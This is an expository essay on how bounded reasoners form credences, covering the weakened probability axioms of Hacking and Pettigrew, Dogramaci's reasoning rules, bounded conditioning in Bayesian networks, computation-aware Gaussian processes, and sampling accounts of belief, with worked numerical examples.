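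Pettigrew shows that the accuracy argument and the betting argument both lead to the rule that a person's credences must be a weighted average of the patterns of true and false in the worlds she hasn't ruled out. Suppose she has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". She hasn't ruled out any of the eight patterns of true and false, so the rule allows any three credences, even a lower one in C than in A. When she notices what C means, she rules out the four patterns in which C doesn't match "A or B". Her credence in C must now be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. If she then discovers that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal that sum.

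She can't reach these new credences by ordinary conditionalization if she had no earlier credence in the statement "C means A or B". In Daniel Garber's account of learning an implication, by contrast, a scientist already has a credence that the implication holds. Under Pettigrew's updating rule, her plan must fit some set of weights on the eight patterns that reproduces her present credences. When she rules out a pattern, she removes its weight and scales up the others.

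But many sets of weights can reproduce the same credences. Suppose she starts with credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C, then notices what C means. The table shows three sets of weights that fit her starting credences, and the credences she would end up with under each.

| Weights before learning | New credence in A | New credence in B | New credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 on all three true, 1/2 on all three false | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
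| 1/8 on each of the eight patterns | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 on only A and C true, 1/2 on only B true | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pettigrew's rule allows all three changes. The dynamic assumption determines a single new credence if she already had a credence in the statement she learned. Otherwise, her starting credences may leave the result unconstrained.

### Do the weakened axioms excuse too much?

Elga and Rayo point out that ordinary standards of rationality allow some failures of logical omniscience but not others. If Watson understands the word "and", it would be irrational for him to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Hacking's axioms probably give the right answer in this case, because anyone who understands the two sentences knows that the first can't be true unless the second is. The axioms are less convincing when applied to a person who never thinks anything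 through. She knows few logical facts, so they place few restrictions on her credences.

Hacking and Pettigrew use Good's theorem on free evidence to explain what is wrong with refusing to think. A person who refuses may be coherent but still make a bad decision, because she should think whenever the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort. Pettigrew uses this to explain why the same ignorance can be worse in one person than in another. A teacher who has derived De Morgan's laws a hundred times has little excuse for doubting them, while a student who has just learned to draw truth tables would have to work much harder to become certain. A being that could reason instantly and without effort should know every logical truth, but it needn't know every fact about the world, because making observations would still take effort.

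This answer fails for people who are confidently wrong. Suppose the bettor gives credence 1 to the second binary product being larger, without calculating either product. She values a bet on it at $2.40, so she expects calculation to add nothing, and she loses 80 cents. The weakened axioms permit her credence, since she doesn't know it is wrong and an equally ignorant opponent can't be sure of beating her.

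*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) makes a more radical objection to a related theory by Robbie Williams, whose axioms depend on what a person thinks might be true. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to rain, 0.5 to snow and 0.75 to rain or snow. This looks like a mistake if she thinks that only one of them can happen. But we can always interpret her as thinking that both might happen, in which case she has broken no rule. Dogramaci worries that nobody could violate such a theory, and he prefers Hacking's axioms because they depend on what a person knows.

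Pettigrew's version doesn't mention knowledge, but he thinks people can violate it. He has proved some logical formulas so often that he has ruled out every world in which they are false. If a malfunction left him with a credence of 0.5 in one of them, he would violate the rule. This is a good answer as long as we can tell what someone has ruled out without looking at her credences. We often can when she has written out a proof, but it is much harder for most everyday reasoning.

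### Long chains of known steps

The weakened axioms may also be too strict. Suppose someone knows that A implies B, that B implies C, and so on up to Z, but has never put the steps together. Because she knows each step, her credence must not fall at any of them, so her credence in Z must be at least as high as her credence in A. If she is certain of A, she must be certain of Z, even if Z is a difficult theorem she has never thought about. If her credence in Z is lower than her credence in A, it must drop at some step, and an opponent can bet against her there without knowing that A implies Z.

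Elga and Rayo use chains like this to argue that a single set of credences can't respect all the obvious implications without also respecting some that aren't obvious. Pettigrew considers a similar worry, that someone might have ruled out every world in which a statement is false without realizing it, and replies that this can't happen. But it seems that it could happen in a long proof, since someone may rule out a few worlds at each step without noticing that none are left in which the conclusion is false.

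Elga and Rayo's solution gives a person several sets of credences, each for a different situation. They compare two people trying to complete a six-letter word that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. The other would be confident that "dreamt" ends in MT if somebody mentioned the word, but she can't use this information while looking at the blank squares. On their theory, she should choose using the credences for the situation she is in. Each set is coherent, but she can respect implications one at a time as her attention moves, without having drawn them all.

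In the blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz finds this idea promising but too crude. People can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and he knows of no theory of this kind that explains why. He also doubts that impossible worlds help. His example is a chess move he makes that allows checkmate in two. He sees no plausible way to describe the impossible situation he supposedly had in mind when he thought the move was safe. He knew how his opponent's bishop could move and what his own replies would be. Explaining the checkmate to him would only help him put together information he already had.

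This is a serious objection to Hacking if learning a fact must mean receiving new information about the world. But he can accept a more modest meaning, in which the bettor learns that the first product is larger when calculating lets her use that fact to choose her bet. That is enough to give the calculation a price. Charging for each step also makes combining eight facts more expensive than combining two, though it doesn't explain where the difficulty comes from.

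### Dogramaci's rules for reasoning

Hacking's axioms apply to a person's credences regardless of how she formed them. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, argues that a credence is rational only if any reasoning that led to it followed correct rules. Someone might read a good study showing that coffee is healthy, ignore it, and become confident that coffee is healthy through wishful thinking. Her credence isn't rational, even though the study supports it. On Dogramaci's view, the bettor who was certain of the wrong product can also be criticized if she chose it because one of its numbers looked lucky, even though Hacking's axioms permit her credence.

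Dogramaci amends the axioms in two ways. They apply to what a person is in a position to know, since otherwise she could escape them by refusing to believe an obvious conclusion. They also apply only to statements that she has considered or ought to have considered. He takes the second condition from Gilbert Harman, who thought it pointless to clutter the mind with trivial consequences. A hiker who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, ought to consider whether she is in danger, but she has no such reason to work out the trillionth digit of pi.

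Dogramaci then adds rules for changing credences. If a person is considering P and Q, can know that if P is true, so is Q, and is less confident of Q than of P, she must raise her credence in Q or lower her credence in P until she is at least as confident of Q as of P. She must make this change because of what she knows about P and Q, not by luck. In a long chain of implications from A to Z, she has to correct only the pair she is considering, so she can be certain of A and still unsure of Z until she has worked through the chain.

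A similar rule applies when exactly one of several statements is true. Suppose a detective knows that either the butler or the maid committed a murder, but not both. He notices that he has credence 0.7 that the butler did it and 0.5 that the maid did. Dogramaci's rule requires him to revise these credences so that they add to 1. He could keep the butler at 0.7 and lower the maid to 0.3, or keep the maid at 0.5 and lower the butler to 0.5. The rule allows either revision, although they leave him with very different opinions about the butler.

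## Credence as an unfinished calculation of a fixed posterior

The rules of Good, Hacking and Dogramaci often leave a person free to choose among several new credences after she has thought, but she has no such freedom when a probability model and the evidence determine the ideal posterior and she lacks only the time to calculate it. For example, a doctor with a statistical model of intensive care may have to decide whether a patient is bleeding internally before her computer has finished calculating the probability. Researchers in artificial intelligence and statistics have developed methods for showing how far such a calculation has got. Bounded conditioning gives a range that contains the ideal posterior and narrows as the calculation continues. Computation-aware Gaussian processes give a probability distribution with extra variance for the unfinished part of the calculation.

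### Why exact inference is costly

A belief network, or Bayesian network, represents a probability model compactly as a diagram, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of a complete description of the patient. To find the probability of bleeding given low blood pressure, the doctor could add up the probabilities of all the descriptions that include both, then divide by the total for those that include low blood pressure. But a network of 37 yes-or-no variables has about 137 billion complete descriptions.

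Some methods avoid much of this adding, but probably none avoids it in every network. *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for exact inference exists.

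The proof turns logic puzzles into belief networks, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B)" becomes a network in which two fair coins decide whether A and B are true, and other nodes work out the formula from the coins. The formula is true only when A and B are both true, which is one of four equally likely outcomes, so its probability is 1/4. If we add "and (not A or not B)", that outcome fails too and the probability drops to 0. So anyone who can compute the probability can tell whether the formula has a solution. If a formula has 50 variables and only one solution, they have to distinguish a probability of 1 in 2^50 from 0.

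An approximate answer need not distinguish 1 in 2^50 from 0, but Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that approximating conditional probabilities is also NP-hard. To see why conditional probabilities are harder, suppose the evidence is that a formula with exactly one solution is true. The probability of A given this evidence is 1 if A is true in the solution and 0 if it is false, so an answer of 0.6 that is sure to be within 0.45 of the truth reveals that A is true. According to Huggins, methods that use random numbers do not avoid this difficulty unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

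These results are about the hardest networks. The network for a logic puzzle is hard because most of its nodes follow from their parents with certainty. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast sampling method for networks whose probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. Exact inference is also easy in networks without loops, where at most one path connects any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It takes time proportional to the size of the network.

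### Bounded conditioning

Judea Pearl's method of conditioning turns a network with loops into a set of easy ones. The doctor picks enough variables to break every loop, then solves the network separately for each combination of their values, which she can do quickly. She averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its combination given the evidence. The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no variable she picks, so she wants to pick as few as possible. *Probabilistic inference in multiply connected belief networks using loop cutsets* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1990) shows that finding the best set of variables is itself NP-hard. The paper uses a quick rule of thumb instead, which is one practical way to stop the regress of calculating how to calculate.

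Even with a good set of variables, there may be too many cases to solve before the doctor has to act. In *Bounded Conditioning*, Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (1989) proposed starting with the most probable cases and working out how much the remaining cases could change the answer.

Let x be "the patient is bleeding internally" and e be "blood pressure is low". The doctor keeps track of three totals:

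- N is the probability of x and e together in the cases she has processed.
- D is the probability of e in those cases.
- R is the prior probability of all the cases she has not processed.

The unprocessed cases also contain some probability n of x and e together, and some probability d of e. She knows neither number, but n cannot exceed d, and d cannot exceed R. The ideal posterior is

P(x | e) = (N + n) / (D + d).

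This is smallest if e is certain in every unprocessed case but x is always false there, so that n is 0 and d is R. To make it as large as possible, x must be true wherever e is, so that n equals d. Since N is no larger than D, adding the same amount to both raises the fraction, and it is largest when that amount is R. Therefore

N / (D + R) ≤ P(x | e) ≤ (N + R) / (D + R).

She cannot improve either bound without more information about the unprocessed cases, because each bound would be exactly right for some way those cases could turn out.

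Suppose there are four cases, with the probabilities in the table. In case 1, the probability of e is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and the probability of x and e together is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The other three cases have a combined prior probability of 0.5. After one case, the lower bound on the probability of x given e is 0.18/0.7 and the upper bound is 0.68/0.7.

| Case | Prior | P(e) in the case | P(x given e) in the case | N so far | D so far | R | Range for P(x given e) |
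|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.257 to 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.20 | 0.457 to 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.228 | 0.350 | 0.05 | 0.570 to 0.695 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.635 |

Each range lies inside the one before it. When the doctor processes a case, she removes its whole prior probability from R and adds only the part where e is true to D. So D + R never rises, and N never falls, which means the lower bound never falls. The same argument applied to "not x" shows that the upper bound never rises. In Hacking's terms, each case she processes makes some values of the ideal posterior personally impossible for her.

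A range can be enough for a decision. If the doctor would operate whenever the probability of bleeding is above 0.4, she can stop after two cases, because she already knows that the ideal posterior is at least 0.457. If her threshold is 0.6, she needs to work through all four cases.

Horvitz and colleagues' 1989 upper bound was looser than the one above. Poole (1993), in *The use of conflicts in searching Bayesian networks*, proved both of the bounds given here for a search through complete descriptions. Bidyuk, Dechter and Rollon (2014), in *Active Tuples-based Scheme for Bounding Posterior Beliefs*, derived them for cases and showed that they are never worse than the 1989 pair. In the example, the 1989 formula gives upper bounds of 2.65 after one case, 1.16 after two and 0.709 after three. Only the third is informative, because no probability exceeds 1.

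The 1989 paper also covers a situation where the doctor can get a narrower range by first working out the probability of e in every case. This tells her how much weight each case carries given the evidence. In the example, case 1 has a weight of 0.2/0.375, or 0.533, and the other three have a combined weight of 0.467. After solving case 1, she knows that the ideal posterior is between 0.480 and 0.947, rather than between 0.257 and 0.971, but she has to do some work on all four cases first.

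### How quickly the range narrows

The range narrows quickly if a few cases carry most of the probability. Horvitz and colleagues compared two imaginary networks in which fixing 15 yes-or-no variables gives 32,768 cases. If all the cases are equally probable, solving 1,941 of them covers about 6% of the probability. If each variable is independently true with probability 0.75, solving the 1,941 most probable cases covers 69%.

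They also ran the method on a 37-variable network for intensive care. Fixing five of the variables gave 108 cases, each of which took about five seconds to solve, so the whole calculation took about nine minutes. The width of the range fell roughly exponentially with time. In another test, they gave the program four observations in turn and let it process only 40 of the 108 cases before each new observation arrived. It still did most of the narrowing in a small fraction of the time a full calculation would have taken. They call this analysis preliminary, and it covers only one realistic network.

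Bidyuk and colleagues later tested a stronger version on several networks. This version uses another algorithm to tighten the bounds on the unprocessed cases, so its ranges are narrower than those the simple formulas would give. For three of these networks, the table shows the average width of the range across all the variables in the network.

| Network | Cases processed | Share of the evidence's probability in those cases | Time in seconds | Average width of the range |
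|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (108 cases) | 25 | 86% | 0.038 | 0.41 |
| | 54 | 99% | 0.059 | 0.13 |
| Growing malting barley | 562 | 1% | 9 | 0.279 |
| | 12,478 | 52% | 139 | 0.219 |
| Medical diagnosis (about 67 million cases) | 121 | 83% | 5 | 0.0486 |
| | 1,757 | 99% | 43 | 0.0003 |

The number of cases in a network is a poor guide to how long a useful answer will take. The medical network has far more cases than the intensive care network, but the program needed only 1,757 of them to find the answers almost exactly. In the barley network, the probability is spread over many cases, and 15 times as much computing narrowed the range by only about a fifth.

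Unlikely evidence also slows the method down. If low blood pressure were ten times rarer in each of the example's four cases, the ideal posterior would still be 0.635. But the range after three cases would be 0.268 to 0.856 instead of 0.570 to 0.695, because N and D would be ten times smaller while R would still be 0.05.

This can leave a range almost useless even after the calculation has covered nearly all of the prior probability. Poole considers a circuit for adding 1,000-bit numbers, with 5,000 gates that each work with probability 0.99999. Suppose all the inputs are 0, but one output is wrongly 1. The descriptions with at most one faulty gate carry 99.88% of the prior probability, but only five of them fit the observation, with a total probability of about 0.000024. The unexamined descriptions have a probability of about 0.0012, 50 times as much. By the formulas above, the range for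 any statement about the circuit is still 0.98 wide. Poole's remedy is to learn from each failed prediction which combinations of working gates the observation rules out, so that the search can skip descriptions containing them.

### From a range to a credence

A person who wants a single credence has to pick a number from the range. Poole suggests the midpoint, which is wrong by at most half the width of the range, or R / (2(D + R)). This limit does not depend on x, so the person can decide how accurate to be before knowing which question they will have to answer.

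Each additional case narrows the range and so lowers the maximum possible error of the midpoint, but the actual error can still grow. In the example, the ideal posterior is 0.635, and the midpoints are 0.614 after one case, 0.674 after two and 0.633 after three. The second case therefore nearly doubles the error, from 0.020 to 0.039.

Midpoints can also be incoherent. Suppose the doctor is considering three diagnoses, exactly one of which is correct. After she solves case 1, the midpoints for the three diagnoses add up to 1.36. She could instead divide R equally among the diagnoses and use (N + R/3) / (D + R) for each, and these credences would add up to 1. But nothing she has calculated justifies treating the diagnoses equally in the cases she hasn't solved. The calculation fixes the range, and she needs a further rule to choose a credence within it.

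When a program decides when to stop, the speed at which the range narrows may matter more than the choice of a point inside it. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), by Horvitz, Cooper and David Heckerman, defines the expected value of computation, which compares the expected benefit of further inference with the loss from delay. Because the range narrows exponentially in the intensive care network, a program can estimate how much another minute would help. In an earlier paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz also required that a reasoner become rational in the ordinary sense once it has enough resources. Bounded conditioning meets this requirement because it ends at the ideal posterior.

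### Gaussian processes

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the temperature at a village between two weather stations. She can use a Gaussian process, which is a prior for an unknown function, here the temperature at every point on a map. The prior gives the function's values at any finite set of points a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two points vary together (their covariance), which is usually high for nearby points.

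Measure temperatures in degrees above the average for the time of year, so that the prior mean is 0 everywhere. Let y be the list of station readings, and k the list of covariances between the village temperature and each reading. Let A be the table of covariances among the readings themselves, with the variance of the measurement error added along the diagonal. If v is the village's prior variance, the ideal posterior for the village has

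mean = kᵀA⁻¹y and variance = v − kᵀA⁻¹k.

Here A⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix A, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the products are defined.

In the example, the prior variance is 1 at every point, and the covariance between the true temperatures at the two stations is 0.5. The measurement error has variance 0.25. A therefore has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The village has covariances of 0.8 and 0.6 with the stations, and the readings are 1 and 0.5. To find A⁻¹y, she solves

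1.25a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.5a + 1.25b = 0.5,

which gives a = 0.762 and b = 0.095. The posterior mean is then 0.8 × 0.762 + 0.6 × 0.095, or 0.667, and a similar calculation gives a variance of 0.413.

With n readings, she has n equations in n unknowns, and the standard way of solving them takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as many stations would take a thousand times as long. Statisticians with large data sets therefore use approximations, and usually treat the approximate answer as if it were the ideal posterior.

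### Adding uncertainty about the calculation

Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, object that this ignores the error from stopping early. Their method comes from probabilistic numerics, a field that assigns a probability distribution to the unknown result of a numerical calculation.

They start with a prior distribution for the solution of the equations, A⁻¹y. At each step, the forecaster chooses a weight for every reading, calculates the weighted sum of the readings, and updates her distribution for the solution. If the columns of a matrix S are the weights from the steps so far, she replaces A⁻¹ in the formulas with

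C = S(SᵀAS)⁻¹Sᵀ.

The new mean is kᵀCy, and the new variance is

v − kᵀCk = [v − kᵀA⁻¹k] + [kᵀ(A⁻¹ − C)k].

The first bracket is the ideal posterior variance, which comes from having limited data. The second is computational uncertainty, which comes from having done only part of the calculation. It shrinks to 0 after at most n steps, provided that no step's weights are a linear combination of the weights from earlier steps. Both brackets contain A⁻¹, which takes too much computation for her to find, but it cancels out when the brackets are added, so she can calculate their sum.

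Suppose she has time for one step and gives the first reading a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Then C has 1/1.25, or 0.8, in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The mean is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.64, and the variance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.488. The table compares this with other ways of using one step. The last column gives her credence that the village is more than half a degree above average.

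| Calculation so far | Mean | Variance | Computational part of the variance | Credence in more than half a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0.587 | 0.31 |
| second reading only | 0.240 | 0.712 | 0.299 | 0.38 |
| sum of the two readings | 0.600 | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.56 |
| first reading only | 0.640 | 0.488 | 0.075 | 0.58 |
| full calculation | 0.667 | 0.413 | 0 | 0.60 |

Wenger and colleagues also prove that the total variance limits the worst possible error. The distance between the true value and the estimated mean is at most the square root of the sum of the total variance and the noise variance, multiplied by a number that measures how irregular the true function is relative to the kernel. This guarantee is weaker than the one from bounded conditioning in one respect, because the forecaster usually doesn't know that number.

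### Each step as conditioning on a summary of the data

The one-step credences in the table are the ones that ordinary conditionalization would give to someone with less data. Suppose a second forecaster has unlimited computing power but only the first reading, which has a covariance of 0.8 with the village and a variance of 1.25. Her posterior mean is 0.8/1.25 × 1, or 0.64, and her posterior variance is 1 − 0.8²/1.25, or 0.488. The first forecaster has the same mean and variance after one step.

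The match also holds when a step combines several readings. Suppose the second forecaster knows only that the two readings add up to 1.5. The covariance of this sum with the village is 0.8 + 0.6, or 1.4, and its variance is 1.25 + 1.25 + 2 × 0.5, or 3.5. Conditioning on the sum gives a mean of 1.4/3.5 × 1.5, or 0.6, and a variance of 1 − 1.4²/3.5, or 0.44, as in the table. Wenger and colleagues note in a footnote that the match holds for any number of steps. After i steps, a person has the same posterior as an ideal reasoner who knows only i weighted sums of the data.

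This makes the forecaster's credences coherent at every stage. They also have the martingale property, as long as she chooses the weights without looking at the readings. After the step on the first reading, she expects the full calculation to leave her mean at 0.64 on average. The computational part of her variance, 0.075, is the variance of the change that the rest of the calculation could make to her mean. Its square root is 0.27, so she shouldn't be surprised if the mean moves by a quarter of a degree. It actually moves by 0.027 degrees. Good's agitation is a similar measure for chess positions.

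Choosing good weights is difficult. If the forecaster gives the first reading twice as much weight as the second, a single step takes her to the full answer for the village, with mean 0.667 and variance 0.413. But she would normally have to solve the equations to find that ratio.

In some methods, the weights depend on the data. The method of conjugate gradients, a standard way of solving large sets of equations, bases each step on the error left by the previous one. In its usual form, it starts with the readings as weights, which here are 1 and 0.5. A forecaster who knows that her weights are the readings already knows both readings, so conditioning on everything she knows would give her the full answer, whatever the village's covariances. The formula for her variance treats the weights as fixed in advance, so the result no longer exactly matches conditionalization.

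This affects whether the stated uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that errors are about as large as the variance implies. The proofs in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) assume that the equation solver's covariance does not depend on the observed readings. Conjugate gradients violates this assumption if the forecaster uses the formula above unchanged.

### Experiments with larger data sets

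Wenger and colleagues tested their method on standard data sets with between 5,287 and 57,247 training examples, repeating each test on ten random splits. They scored the predictions by average error and by negative log likelihood, which, like the Brier score, penalizes confident mistakes. In one comparison, they tested it against a widely used program that also relies on conjugate gradients. The two methods always gave the same mean and had nearly the same scores, but the new one needed half as much computation because it reused its work on the mean to get the variance.

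They also compared the method with a popular approximation called SVGP, which summarizes the data through a small set of chosen points. Using the same points, the computation-aware version had better scores than SVGP on every data set, except when there were very few points. They had tuned the model's settings for SVGP, which makes the result more impressive. However, the two methods were not given equal computing time. The time per step grows with the square of the number of examples in the computation-aware version, but only in proportion to that number in SVGP. The experiment shows that extra computation can improve the predictions from a given set of points, but not that it is the best use of a fixed amount of time.

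A later paper, *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024), removed much of this disadvantage by restricting each step to a small part of the data, so that the running time grows in proportion to the number of examples. It reports training on up to 1.8 million examples in a few hours on one graphics processor. A full table of covariances for that many examples would have over three trillion entries. *Affine Tracing* (2026), a paper on equation solvers that track their own uncertainty, describes these Gaussian processes as an emerging use for such solvers. It adds that the computation is efficient only if the user needs just a small summary of the function, such as its values at a few test points.

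### The model and its arithmetic

Both methods take the probability model as given. If the doctor in the bleeding example thought harder about her priors, she might decide that she had mixed up those of cases 1 and 3, which should be 0.15 and 0.5. The ideal posterior would then be 0.346, well outside the range of 0.570 to 0.695 that she had after three cases, although those bounds were correct for her original model.

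The forecaster has the same problem. If she changed her assumed variance for the measurement error from 0.25 to 1, the full calculation would give a mean of 0.453 instead of 0.667. This shift is eight times as large as the shift from finishing the original calculation after using the first reading. Her computational uncertainty did not allow for this shift because it covers only the equations, not the choice of numbers in them.

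*Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* addresses part of this objection by choosing the model's settings and the weights for each step together, so that limited computation distorts the choice of settings less. But the search for settings is also a calculation that has to stop at some point, and a forecaster who uses only the best settings found so far leaves out her uncertainty about what a longer search would have found.

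The methods also assume that the reasoner does each arithmetic step perfectly. The doctor is certain that 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2, and the forecaster is certain of every weighted sum she calculates. This assumption is reasonable for a computer doing millions of simple operations, but it restricts the kinds of thinking the methods can describe. For example, bounded conditioning doesn't work for Savage's remote digit of pi, because the method needs a prior that spreads probability over the ten digits, and a standard probability model cannot supply one.

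## Credence as a tally of samples

A doctor without time to work through every case can imagine patients at random and count them. Suppose she imagines each kind of patient as often as it would occur under her probability model. If 7 of the first 10 patients with low blood pressure are bleeding internally, she can report a credence of 0.7. Statisticians do this with computers and call it Monte Carlo estimation. Some psychologists and philosophers think everyday judgments arise in a similar way. On their view, the mind generates possibilities at random, and a credence summarizes a limited number of these draws. The budget is the number of draws, and the target is the proportion that unlimited draws would give.

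### Icard's thesis

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied a person's subjective probabilities to her choices, especially the bets she would accept. Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* ties these probabilities to a process in her head. A propensity is a physical tendency, such as a roulette wheel's 1 in 38 chance of landing on 7. Icard proposes that a person's subjective probability that a room contains a chair is the propensity of her mental model of rooms to produce one with a chair. She doesn't need to store the number anywhere.

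Icard illustrates this with a Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network. It has five nodes, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and each node is either on or off. Every pair of nodes has a weight, which is positive if the two objects tend to occur together and negative if they don't. The machine repeatedly picks a node at random and adds up the weights that connect it to the nodes that are on. If the total is t, it turns the chosen node on with probability 1/(1 + e^−t) and otherwise turns it off. After enough updates, the objects whose nodes are on make up an imagined room, which counts as one draw.

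We hold the window and lamp nodes on to ask about rooms that have both. Their weights with the chair total 2.0, so if the stove and sink are off, the chair comes on with probability 0.88. If the stove is on, its weight of −1.1 reduces the total to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71. Over many draws, 81% of rooms with a window and a lamp have a chair, compared with 24% of rooms with a stove and a sink.

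The example is part of Icard's answer to three common doubts about probabilities in the mind. One doubt is that there would be too many of them to store. Schwarz's robot had this problem, and Gilbert Harman raised it for human minds. Five objects already give 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities, but the machine stores only ten weights. Forty objects give more than a trillion rooms but only 780 weights. However, weights between pairs cannot represent every pattern. For example, sinks and chairs rarely occur together in general, but they might in rooms with a minibar.

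Some questions are hard to answer even when the model is stored compactly. In the logic puzzles that make exact inference hard, for example, drawing a sample in which the formula is true means solving the puzzle. Icard accepts that even nearly perfect answers are infeasible for many models, and expects human performance to be far from perfect.

Another doubt is about precision, since it seems absurd to ask whether someone's probability of a chair is 0.81 or 0.81001. Icard replies that a propensity can have an exact value that is hard to measure, as in any other physical system that scientists cannot open up. The person herself has no better access to it, and would need more than a billion draws to tell 0.81 from 0.81001 by counting.

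The third doubt comes from experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people judged "A and B" more probable than A alone. Tallies can be incoherent in this way if a person uses different draws for each question, even though propensities can't be, since every imagined room with a stove and a sink has a stove. In Icard's machine, about 30% of rooms have a stove and about 17% have both a stove and a sink. If someone draws three rooms to judge the probability of a stove and three new ones to judge the probability of a stove and a sink, the second tally will be higher about 18% of the time.

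Chance alone would make people lean the right way on average, so a mistake that most people make in the same direction must come from biased draws. Tversky and Kahneman found that people think English words are more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as their second-to-last letter, although every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that position. Icard suggests, only as a possible explanation, that people search memory separately for each kind of word and that "ing" words come to mind more easily.

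### The error of a tally

If a generator produces an outcome with probability p on each independent draw, the proportion of N draws with that outcome is p on average, with variance p(1 − p)/N. When p is 0.7, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is 0.46 after one draw, 0.14 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

If p is also the real frequency of the outcome, the expected Brier score with N draws is p(1 − p) × (1 + 1/N). When p is 0.7, a person who knows p and reports it scores 0.21 on average. Someone who reports the result of a single draw has to say 0 or 1, and scores 0.42 on average.

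Unlike bounded conditioning, a tally doesn't give the doctor a range that is certain to contain the ideal posterior. But its error doesn't depend on the number of cases. If the doctor can draw patients from her model, ten draws are as informative in a network with 67 million cases as in one with four.

### Why one draw can be enough

People often have to choose between options rather than report a probability, and a rough tally may be good enough for that. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a driver who must take either a bridge or a tunnel to the airport. She imagines the traffic a few times and takes the route that is better in most of those imagined cases.

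Suppose the bridge is the better choice with probability p, where p is at least 0.5. Let q be the probability that most of her k draws favour the bridge. She is right if she takes the bridge and it is better, or takes the tunnel and that is better, so her chance of success is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If p is 0.7, one draw favours the bridge with probability 0.7, and she picks the faster route with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Three draws raise this to 61.4% and five to 63.5%. More draws can't take her above 70%, because the tunnel is faster 30% of the time. Tossing a coin would give her 50%, so the first draw provides 8 of the 20 percentage points she could gain, and the next two add only 3.4.

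She doesn't know p in advance. If every value from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, her average chance of success after an odd number of draws k is 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)). This is 66.7% after one draw and approaches 75% as k grows.

Thinking also takes time that she could spend on other decisions. In the table, she makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, taking two seconds to act and a quarter of a second for each draw. She earns $1 for each right answer. In the last column, she also loses $1 for each wrong one.

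| Draws per decision | Success if p is 0.7 | Average success over all p | Decisions per minute | Earnings per minute | Earnings with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | $15.00 | $0 |
| 1 | 58.0% | 66.7% | 26.7 | $17.78 | $8.89 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 70.0% | 21.8 | $15.27 | $8.73 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 71.4% | 18.5 | $13.19 | $7.91 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 72.2% | 16.0 | $11.56 | $7.11 |

One draw earns the most under either payment scheme. Vul and colleagues found that with a penalty, one draw is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing. They speculate that ratios near ten are reasonable for laboratory tasks, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds. If a draw takes as long as acting and mistakes carry no penalty, the best policy is to guess at random.

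To choose well, the driver only needs to know whether p is above or below one half. Estimating p precisely would take far more samples. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 observations to be practically certain of a proportion to within 1/50.

The result depends on the stakes being similar across outcomes. In Russian roulette, a player who imagines pulling the trigger once has a 5 in 6 chance of imagining an empty chamber, and a player who imagines it three times still has a 58% chance of never imagining the bullet. Vul and colleagues suggest that a mind could avoid this by sampling high-stakes outcomes more often.

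### Deciding when to stop

A person can use fewer draws if she decides when to stop as she goes, instead of fixing the number in advance. If she plans to follow the majority of five and the first three agree, the other two can't change her choice. When p is 0.7, stopping as soon as the majority is settled leads to the same choices with an average of 3.9 draws instead of five. Vul and colleagues tested two stopping rules that depend on the results of the draws so far, and found that the best number of draws was still very low.

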